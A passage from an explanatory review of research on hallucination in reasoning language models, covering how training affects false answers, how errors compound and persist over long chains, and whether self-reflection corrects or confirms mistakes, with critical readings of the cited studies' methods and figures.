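| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. All three models trained with reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and all five with fine-tuning alone had a lower average across the two tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages of training generally reduces hallucination and that using only one increases it.

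The table's evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. The study measures accuracy, so a refusal counts the same as a false answer. The Qwen3-32B row compares two modes of one trained model, so it does not test a training recipe. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-9B are finished assistants, not the base models from which R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B were trained. The released models in the study also differ in data, size and developer, and the researchers acknowledge that a proper test would control the training itself.

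They propose two behaviours that could explain the losses. In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same faulty idea. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the trace. One distilled model, for example, settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers and then answered Fred Hager. (The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

Flaw repetition appeared in about 6% of the wrong answers from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full training, compared with 15–18% for DeepMath-Zero and 10–18% for a distilled model. Mismatches were rarer, at 4–5% for DeepMath-Zero and under 2% for the others. Even in DeepMath-Zero, the two behaviours together account for less than a quarter of the errors. When a model repeats itself until it runs out of space, as in the paper's example, it gives no answer, so some of the lost accuracy comes from missing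 answers rather than false ones.

Yao and colleagues also examined calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and treated the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had full training. It rose in all three models with incomplete training, and the largest rise was in Qwen3-14B, from 0.110 to 0.183. Poor calibration of this kind would make it harder to judge from a model's confidence when it should decline to answer.

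The paper also reports an experiment that used a small classifier to predict, from a model's hidden states, whether its answer would be correct. Nine of the ten published results are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a copying error. The experiment therefore cannot be used as evidence that training erased the models' internal signs of uncertainty.

### What has changed since o3?

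OpenAI's later models appear to make fewer false statements in conversations like those of ordinary users. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI reported incorrect-claim rates of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of responses with at least one major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively, so GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures. According to AI Tools Verified (2026), OpenAI said in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts.

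None of these numbers can be compared with o3's 33% on PersonQA, because PersonQA's questions were chosen to provoke hallucinations, while the GPT-5 tests imitate everyday use, where most claims are easier to get right. Even tests with the same name may change between releases. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that safety evaluation scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable because graders and datasets change. The figures also compare successive models, so they cannot separate the effect of thinking from the effects of better training data or a greater willingness to decline to answer. The comparison by Calderon and colleagues of models with thinking on and off, which includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, is more informative about the effect of thinking, although it measures recall and not the rate of false answers.

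### How strong is the causal evidence?

In the review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (October 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues looked for proof that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. None of the 58 sources they examined met their standard, which required a single intervention, with everything else held fixed, to improve reasoning by more than a chosen margin and reduce factual reliability by more than another.

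Yao and colleagues compare models that differ in data, rewards and training methods all at once. Zhao and colleagues hold the model fixed in many of their comparisons, but they measure the length of reasoning, not its quality, and their results also depend on how willing the models are to answer. Other studies found more hallucinations in long answers from R1 and QwQ-32B than in those from selected models that answer directly. However, the answers also differed in detail, and a more detailed answer contains more claims that can be false. One comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off found that thinking improved factual accuracy overall, although it also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

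Yu and colleagues say the trade-off remains unresolved. One plausible cause is a reward that credits correct final answers but not honest refusals, which would teach a model to guess. To test this, they propose training copies of one base model that differ only in the reward, with several training runs for each reward, and recording both false answers and refusals on the same questions.

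## How does one false step spread through a long chain?

Even a very reliable model will eventually make a mistake if it writes enough steps. Later steps may then build on the false statement, as when the model in the primes example added 91 to its total. The mistake's presence in the text may also make new, unrelated errors more likely, or the model may correct it. The simplest mathematical model of a long chain assumes that any mistake ruins the answer, that mistakes do not lead to others, and that none are corrected.

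### The compounding formula

Suppose each step is right with probability p, whatever happened before it. Two steps are both right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which the chance of success falls to one half, set pⁿ = ½ and take logarithms:

n = ln(½) / ln p ≈ 0.693 / (1 − p).

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to one half |
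|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Making errors ten times rarer lets a model complete a chain about ten times longer. A gain from 99% to 99.9% therefore looks small on a test of single steps but matters a great deal on long tasks, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun popularized a pessimistic reading of the same formula: if every token carries a fixed risk of error, models that write one token at a time must fail on long outputs. Yet reasoning models regularly reach correct answers after thousands of tokens, so some of the assumptions must be wrong.

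One is that every step carries the same risk. Restating a question is much safer than deciding whether 91 is prime. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, which have a high error rate, and the rest, which have a very low one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If 20 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% risk of error and the others have none, the chance of success is 82%. The paper cites an estimate that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If the share stays fixed as the text grows, the chance of success still falls exponentially, though more slowly. To avoid this, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the total. The paper proposes that it does, but does not test this against data.

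The risk of an error at each step can also rise along the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks such as permutation puzzles, in which a model must keep track of an exact arrangement. They assume that the error rate rises linearly. With their standard parameters, it starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, so the chance of a flawless chain falls to one half after 22 steps, compared with about 35 at a constant 2%. They estimated these parameters from overall accuracy, not from the error rate at each step.

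Errors are not independent either. Guo and colleagues found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. A flawless chain contains no error that could trigger others, so this clustering does not make flawless chains rarer. For a given average error rate, it makes them more common. If 1% of chains were wrong at every step and the rest never were, 99% would be flawless at any length. An error rate that rises with length is a better explanation for the steep decline of AI agents on longer tasks than correlated errors, the explanation given in *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

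The assumption that matters most is the absence of repair. Let e be the chance that a sound chain goes wrong at a given step, and r the chance that a chain already off course returns to a sound one. If a share a of chains is on course now, the share after the next step is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)r,

which settles at r / (r + e). With e at 1% and r at 5%, about 83% of chains are on course after 100 steps, and the same share after 10,000. Without repair, 37% would remain after 100 steps and practically none after 10,000.

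AI agents can fail to correct a mistake even when evidence of it is available. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using Anthropic's Claude to label them. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover.

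### Do a model's own errors cause new ones?

Measuring how an error affects later steps requires a task whose steps are easy to check. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. Each turn named one or more of these words, and the model had to add their values to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both is 57. The prompt provides all the values and the words to add, so the task tests only whether the model can carry out a plan.

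When a model keeps a running total, one wrong total can make every later one wrong, even if the model makes no further mistake. To separate these inherited errors from new ones, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. In a similar task, *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) found that wrong answers after the first error were consistent with the corrupted total, although the test did not allow recovery.

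The experiments tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, first without any written reasoning and with one word per turn. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The models could look up values or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping a running total.

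The decline could come from the conversation's growing length or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

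Length affected larger models less. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The proposed explanation is that another error is a plausible continuation of a history full of errors. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for GPT-4's false claims about prime numbers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that length and earlier errors have separate effects in long answers.

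*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for self-conditioning. Let q̄ be the error rate after a clean history, and suppose that the error rates of all earlier steps, added together and multiplied by a constant c, raise the rate at step t:

qₜ = q̄ + c(q₁ + … + qₜ₋₁), which gives qₜ = q̄(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

With q̄ at 0.1% and c at 0.02, the error rate reaches 0.7% by step 100. These values are only illustrative, since the paper does not estimate c for any model.

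If old mistakes cause new ones, removing them from the input should help. Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B to its most recent turns, and the shorter this window was, the longer the model kept an accurate running total. The method suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A proof, however, may depend on a result from 50 steps earlier, which a short window would remove. An agent's mistakes can also have effects outside its input, a problem named in the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). For example, if an agent has renamed the wrong account, deleting the record of that action does not restore the name.

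### Does thinking remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern of earlier answers. Or the models may have ignored those answers, which their reasoning traces did not mention.

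This result is weak evidence about errors within a single trace. The inserted mistakes were answers from earlier turns, and the software had removed the thinking behind them. A false step in the current trace is harder to ignore because it is part of the argument the model is still developing. Gemma 3 models still showed self-conditioning when they reasoned step by step without special training and had earlier reasoning in their input.

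Reasoning models also do worse after seeing a complete but incorrect solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed one or two incorrect solutions in the prompt and told models to check them before solving the problem again. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20 percentage points. On 13 selected problems from the 2025 AIME, one wrong solution reduced gpt-oss-20b's score from 52% to 19% and GPT-5's from 88% to 82%. Accuracy still fell when the solution was explicitly labelled as wrong. In a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution more closely when they had seen it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that failed attempts inside a long trace may have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

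Written reasoning greatly increases how much a model can do in one response. When Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could add the numbers for only a few words without written reasoning, whereas R1 managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. However, this task is not a pure test of a long chain, because the numbers can be added in any order and in separate groups.

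### How a wrong count persists

An error can last a long time without causing new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the code if it had seen it before.

In 20 runs, the model got the count right all 8,000 times. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in the codes and sums stayed below 1%. Even useful text could cause errors, with the count going wrong in six of eight runs when the task's rules were repeated before each record. The added text mainly affected the value the model had to carry forward, which a single overall failure rate would have hidden.

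Serval then changed one count in the model's history to ten more than the true number. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number, and its count was still ten too high 20 steps later. Each step was correct in itself, because the model kept adding one. When every new message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs recovered, usually at the next step.

The model also became worse at recognising repeated codes after step 200, even in runs with no earlier errors. Self-conditioning therefore can't explain all late mistakes, although this comparison rests on only five late errors on each of two computers. The study mainly covers one small model and a very simple counter. A reasoning model might recount the records instead of continuing from the false value.

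### Following false claims through a trace

In ordinary prose, it is harder to see which statements depend on which. Lu and colleagues tried to trace this dependence in DeepSeek-R1 as part of their audit of hallucinations about internet standards. They chose standards documents called RFCs because readers can check claims against the text. Some of their questions contained no errors, such as which earlier document a particular RFC replaced. Others asked why something was the case and included three false facts. R1 corrected all three in all five attempts for only 92 of 863 such questions, or 11%.

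The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, under human supervision, to divide each trace into separate claims and mark the false ones. For each false claim, they recorded whether the rest of the trace accepted, corrected or rejected it. They also counted reflections and expressions of doubt. The table gives averages per trace, except for the percentages.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers to error-free questions | Wrong answers to questions with false facts |
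|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Share of the model's own false claims that it accepted | 74% | 46% | 56% |
| Explicit reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

The 74% in the first column is based on very few false claims. The results for questions containing three planted false facts are more revealing. On average, R1 accepted only 0.76 of these facts but made 5.25 false claims of its own. In some traces, it identified a planted fact as wrong and then made up technical reasons why it might be true.

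R1 could also go badly wrong when the question wasn't misleading. Asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced, it gave RFC 3866 a false title about email headers, though the document is about language tags. That title led it to consider several email standards and then to invent an extract from the RFC Editor's website that repeated the title. From this extract, R1 wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

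Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection increases a model's confidence in false claims. The wording of the traces gives little support for this, because wrong answers came with more hedging. In the RFC 3866 trace, R1 moved from statements to questions before settling on its answer. The paper includes an equation for changes in confidence, but the researchers acknowledge that they judged confidence by reading traces rather than measuring it. Right answers also came from open-ended "why" questions, while the first group of wrong answers came from questions about details such as dates and document numbers. Some of the extra hedging may reflect how hard such details are to recall.

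The researchers then edited 40 traces that had led to wrong answers. They inserted a correction before, at or after the first false claim, deleted the text that followed, and had a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 continue from there. The model accepted about 72% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of cases ended without a hallucination. Early corrections had more effect than late ones. Removing one false claim often seems not to be enough, because the model can produce another. However, the smaller model probably contained less information about the standards than R1 did, so R1 itself might have recovered more often.

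When false claims were inserted into 30 traces that had led to right answers, some reached the final answer, while the model dropped others within a few steps. A false statement in a trace can therefore cause a wrong answer, but does not always.

### Is there an intrinsic limit on length?

Liao (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* that reasoning written one token at a time must break down beyond a certain length, even when every step is simple. In the paper's setup, one of two equally likely conclusions is right, and Zₜ is the model's state after t steps. The "decision advantage" ρₜ measures how well an ideal observer could identify the right conclusion from Zₜ, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty).

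The theory applies to a single path with no branching, backtracking or resets, and with no outside information that fully removes accumulated noise. Its central assumption concerns two sets of possible states, one for each conclusion being right. Every step must make these sets harder to tell apart by at least a fixed factor η, which is less than 1. The rest follows quickly. After one step the advantage is at most ηρ₀, after two it is at most η²ρ₀, and after t steps

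ρₜ ≤ ηᵗρ₀.

The advantage therefore falls below any chosen threshold τ by the length

L* = ln(ρ₀/τ) / (−ln η).

With η at 0.99, ρ₀ at 1 and τ at 0.1, L* is about 229 steps.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on η being less than 1. Liao acknowledges that this is an assumption, not something derived from how language models work. There is good reason to doubt it, because the question stays in the model's input as long as the text fits within the model's limit. An ideal observer could reread a mathematics question and solve it again after ten steps or 10,000, so ρₜ need not fall at all. Real models do use long inputs less well, as the running-sum experiments show, but the theorem does not establish how much less well, so that has to be measured.

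Liao's tests do not establish the assumption either. One simulates a search for a single correct sequence of actions, with no feedback until the end. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, random guessing takes about a million attempts on average. A recognisable landmark halfway reduces this to about 2,000. The simulation shows how long blind search can take, but it involves no language model. A second test places a simulated agent on a line and sometimes reverses its moves. Liao adds these reversals by hand, and the paper describes the set-up without reporting any measurements.

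In the third test, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o navigated a text-based game. Agents explored more of the game and backtracked less when a program periodically reset their progress and prevented them from repeating moves. But Liao stored each model's choice for a given room and set of actions, and reused it whenever the same situation arose. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same room can easily walk in circles, and a ban on repeated moves will stop this. Since the stored choices did not depend on the agent's history, the experiment cannot show that a longer history made the model's reasoning worse.

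At most, then, the theory sets a limit on chains that lose information at every step and never recover it, not on systems that include repair. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without error. It divided the work among many separate calls to a language model and took votes on each move, so an occasional wrong proposal did not become the starting point for the next move. This fits Liao's advice to break long tasks into short segments. A model working alone in one trace has no such vote and must rely on its own checks to catch a false step.

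## Does self-reflection correct errors or confirm them?

Reasoning models often check an answer after stating it, but most of these checks leave the answer unchanged, whether it is right or wrong. On mathematics problems, the text after the first answer adds only a few percentage points of accuracy. Prompting a model to reconsider can make it correct many more errors, but it can also make it abandon right answers, so reflection improves accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it breaks.

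### Repairs and losses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then reflects on every answer, repairing 25% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones. It gains ten right answers and loses six, so its score rises to 64. In general, if a is the accuracy before reflection, c the share of right answers spoiled and f the share of wrong answers repaired, the new accuracy is

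a′ = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)f.

Accuracy rises only if a is below f / (f + c), which is about 71% with these rates. Out of 100 questions, a model that starts at 80% would correct five wrong answers and change eight right ones to wrong, ending at 77%. The same ability to reflect can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

The formula has the same form as the one for chains that go off course and recover, so repeated rounds at fixed rates move accuracy towards f / (f + c). In practice the rates will probably change, since a model will tend to fix its easiest errors first.

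*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. For questions of medium difficulty, prompting the model to reflect helped when most or all of its sampled answers were wrong, but often did harm when half or more were right.

### What happens after the first answer?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models change their answers. Eight open-weight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, each wrote 3,427 traces for problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and the researchers counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. People checked 426 of the candidates and judged about 94% to be correctly identified.

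More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning the model kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4–3.5 percentage points to accuracy. The table gives percentages averaged across the five benchmarks. The last column applies the formula above. The gain cannot exceed (1 − a)f, so f must be at least the gain divided by 1 − a.

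| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 |
| Magistral Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 |
| R1 (May 2025) distilled into Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 |
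| R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 |

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is. Most first answers were already right, so most reflections should have confirmed them. A trace also usually contains several reflections, and only one of them needs to fix a wrong answer.

The effect of reflection differs greatly between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On MATH-500, a relatively easy set, R1's accuracy rose from 95.2% to 98.4%, so reflection corrected at least two-thirds of its wrong first answers. Some of these may not be real corrections. For example, if a problem has several solutions, the first candidate might include only one. On the much harder 2024 AIME, the eight models' changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1. Yet models generally reflected more on the easier problems. Magistral Small stated an average of 9.3 candidate answers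 per trace on MATH-500 and 3.9 on the 2024 AIME.

Kang and colleagues also removed these reflections by training a small model to detect candidate answers and stopping Qwen3-8B at the first one. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on average, and the number of tokens fell by 29.9%. The accuracy loss is close to the 3.5 points that reflection added in the earlier measurement, which suggests that the gain was real.

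However, the study counts only reflection that follows a first candidate answer. Qwen3-8B wrote more than 10,000 tokens on average before its first candidate on the 2024 AIME, which leaves plenty of room for earlier checks. If the model in the primes example had retested 91 and removed it before adding up the list, its first candidate answer would have been right, and the study would not have counted the correction. The results show that checking a finished answer adds little on these problems. They do not measure how much checking helps a model reach that answer, so they do not settle Chen and colleagues' claim that reflection constrains drift.

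### Checks that only affirm

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-affirmation reflection" for a reflection that merely endorses what the model has already written. The paper describes them as redundant steps that often follow correct reasoning, but in its own example the model's answer is wrong. The problem asks how many ways three different maths books and five different English books can be arranged on a shelf, keeping each subject together. The model reaches 4,320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The right answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. The model's figure would be right if only the maths books had to stay together, so the model confirmed a misreading of the question.

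The researchers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to find self-affirming reflections in traces from a small distilled model. Its labels were 80.6% accurate on a hand-labelled test set. Opening words such as "Wait" tended to have a lower probability in self-affirming reflections than in other reflections, which suggests that the distilled model could easily have continued without the check.

They then set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it fell below a threshold. Across five reasoning models, this shortened the output by 8.4–18.7% with almost no change in accuracy, so many hesitant checks seem to add little to accuracy. The result does not show that reflection as a whole is unnecessary, because the method keeps high-probability uses of "wait" and a model can still begin a check with another word.

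### Do changes of approach help?

DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the model interrupted itself with "wait" and re-evaluated its solution. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such moments improve accuracy. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces at successive stages of training. They counted a trace as containing a shift in reasoning only if it had an explicit cue, such as "wait", and GPT-4o judged that the model then materially revised its plan.

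Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces. In the main experiment, which used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.57% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of the others. This looks like strong evidence against changing course, but most of the gap comes from combining three very different tasks:

| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without a shift |
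|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour (sliding-block puzzles) | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift. These puzzles made up about 83% of the traces with a shift but 41% of the others. Even if shifts made no difference within any task, about 5% of traces with a shift would be correct, compared with about 16% of the rest. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for roughly 11 points of the 14-point gap in accuracy.

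Within mathematics the gap is still 18 points, but harder problems may cause both more shifts and more failures. Comparing traces for the same problem gives an estimated penalty of about 8 points across all temperatures and 6 points at 0.7. An appendix gives penalties of only 0.3–1.1 points at three lower temperatures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

None of these estimates shows that shifts cause errors. A model is more likely to change course when its first approach isn't working, so traces with a shift may already have been heading for a wrong answer. To measure the effect of the shift, researchers would have to compare continuations from the same point with and without a change of approach.

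The traces were also short, because the mathematics prompt limited each response to 750 tokens. Under the same protocol, DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in 54% of the MATH-500 traces without a shift and 20% of those with one. Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% accuracy for a later version of R1 on the same benchmark, where it used an average of 2,241 tokens to reach its first candidate answer. A model that changes its approach near a 750-token limit may have no room to finish the new one, so the study that set this limit is weak evidence about long chains of thought.

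### Asking a model to reconsider

In the same study, the researchers tested prompted reconsideration by querying the model again after its first response, with an added sentence that began, "Wait, we need to reconsider". On mathematics, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of responses, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The first responses included about 103,000 right answers and 217,000 wrong ones, so the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers (c) and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones (f). Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

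The table applies the same calculation to the other results. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | First response | Right answers spoiled (c) | Wrong answers repaired (f) | Second response | f / (f + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 32.2 | 23 | 23 | 40.6 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 9.7 | 62 | 7 | 10.2 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 55.1 | 17 | 34 | 61.1 | 67 |
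| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 44.2 | 37 | 22 | 40.0 | 37 |

Llama corrected wrong answers about as often as the smallest Qwen model, but it changed many more right answers to wrong ones. Its initial accuracy was above the level at which corrections and new errors balance, so reconsidering lowered its accuracy. On crosswords, the small Qwen model lost most of its right answers but gained almost the same number of new ones.

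d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro do not report a control in which the model simply answers again without the extra sentence. Such a control matters because a model can turn a wrong answer into a right one by chance. If it solves a certain problem in half of its attempts, a fresh attempt will repair half of its wrong answers and spoil half of its right ones without any reflection.

Resampling alone would lose about as many correct answers as it gained, so it cannot explain the net gain of 27,000, though it could explain many of the individual changes in both directions. The added sentence also told the model to think step by step, which might have helped even without casting doubt on the first response. A second control could test this by replacing the instruction to reconsider with a neutral one.

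The second response helped most when the first had high entropy, meaning the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. In a slightly larger set of mathematics traces, accuracy rose by 15 points for the 20% with the highest entropy and by 6 points for the rest. This seems to support asking a model to reconsider only when it is uncertain.

The formula provides a simpler explanation. Only 20% of the high-entropy responses were right at first, compared with 36% of the others, so there were more errors to repair. With c and f fixed at the values for all mathematics traces, the predicted gains are 14 points for the high-entropy responses and 7 for the others, close to those observed. Entropy may therefore be useful mainly because it identifies answers likely to be wrong. In a regression on these traces that controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right,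 entropy had almost no further association with success, although the association was strong in a smaller test with three other wordings.

### Can models correct errors that someone else has inserted?

When a model leaves an error in place, it may be unable to recognise the error, or it may be able to but never check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by presenting the same error in two ways. In one condition, the user's message contained the error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, Tsui placed it in the model's own unfinished response and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in accuracy between the two:

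blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when errors appear in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own response has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors tested included wrong answers to trivial questions and real mistakes from mathematics solutions written by models.

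Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as R1's 90.8%. The models could evidently have corrected many of these errors but had not started to check.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and in some cases did better when the error was their own. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several datasets for ordinary assistants, the median number of words such as "wait" or "hold on" per example was zero, while in two datasets of reasoning traces it was 30 and 170. When Tsui fine-tuned a Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on mathematics too, although very few of the traces were about it.

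Inserted errors may be easier to correct than a model's own, because many are mistakes the model would not have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case prompting them to check would not be enough.

Reasoning models can also accept an inserted error that contradicts the steps before it. In *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025), researchers took correct traces from R1, changed digits in the results, and gave each altered trace to a model as its "previous thought". In one case, R1 worked through 38,697,082 × 4,133,991 again and reached a final addition whose correct total was 159,973,388,714,262, but it wrote the altered total, which had 389 in place of 388.

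On six word problems, R1 and two other Chinese models, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao, adopted the altered result every time, while OpenAI's o3-mini never did. Adding a statement that the earlier thinking was wrong reduced how often R1 adopted it to about two-thirds and had no effect on Kimi or Doubao. R1 avoided the altered result every time only when the researchers made its response begin by rejecting the earlier thinking.

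Cui and colleagues' test is very small and uses models from early 2025, but its result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that wrong solutions in a prompt reduce accuracy even when the prompt labels them as wrong. The result seems to conflict with Tsui's for reasoning models. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues kept the correct steps and changed only their results, so a detailed argument appeared to support the false number.

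The position of an error warning may also matter. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts telling reasoning models that an early step was wrong. When the prompt came before the first complete solution, the models made a real correction 67.1% of the time, and in most other cases made a fake correction, which left the error in place. When it came after the first solution, fake corrections and refusals to correct were more common than real corrections. This gives some support to the idea that checks before the first candidate answer, which Kang and colleagues could not count, are more useful than those after it.

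### Tasks without a single right answer

A model can often check an answer in mathematics by substituting it back into the problem, but many other tasks offer no such test. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the obvious answer is wrong and the right one takes a little thought. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Each new question had to be clear, have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and not copy an existing test question. Three language models judged the questions.

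At first, 23.0% of the questions passed. The models then made another attempt at each failed question, in most cases after writing an explanation of the failure or advice on how to avoid it. The pass rate rose to 44.1%, but it could not have fallen, because the models replaced only failed questions and c was therefore zero.

A second attempt with the same 23% chance of success would have raised the pass rate to about 41% without any reflection. This comparison is rough, because the failed questions came disproportionately from models that were worse at the task. Even so, the second attempt alone could explain most of the improvement.

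The models also tended to repeat their mistakes. Of 120 failures the researchers could categorise, 97 led to another failure of the same kind. When a second attempt failed, it had the original fault in 89% of cases after a simple retry and in 84–85% after the model had written its own advice, so reflection made models only slightly less likely to repeat a fault. Models with reasoning training did not gain more from reflection than the others.

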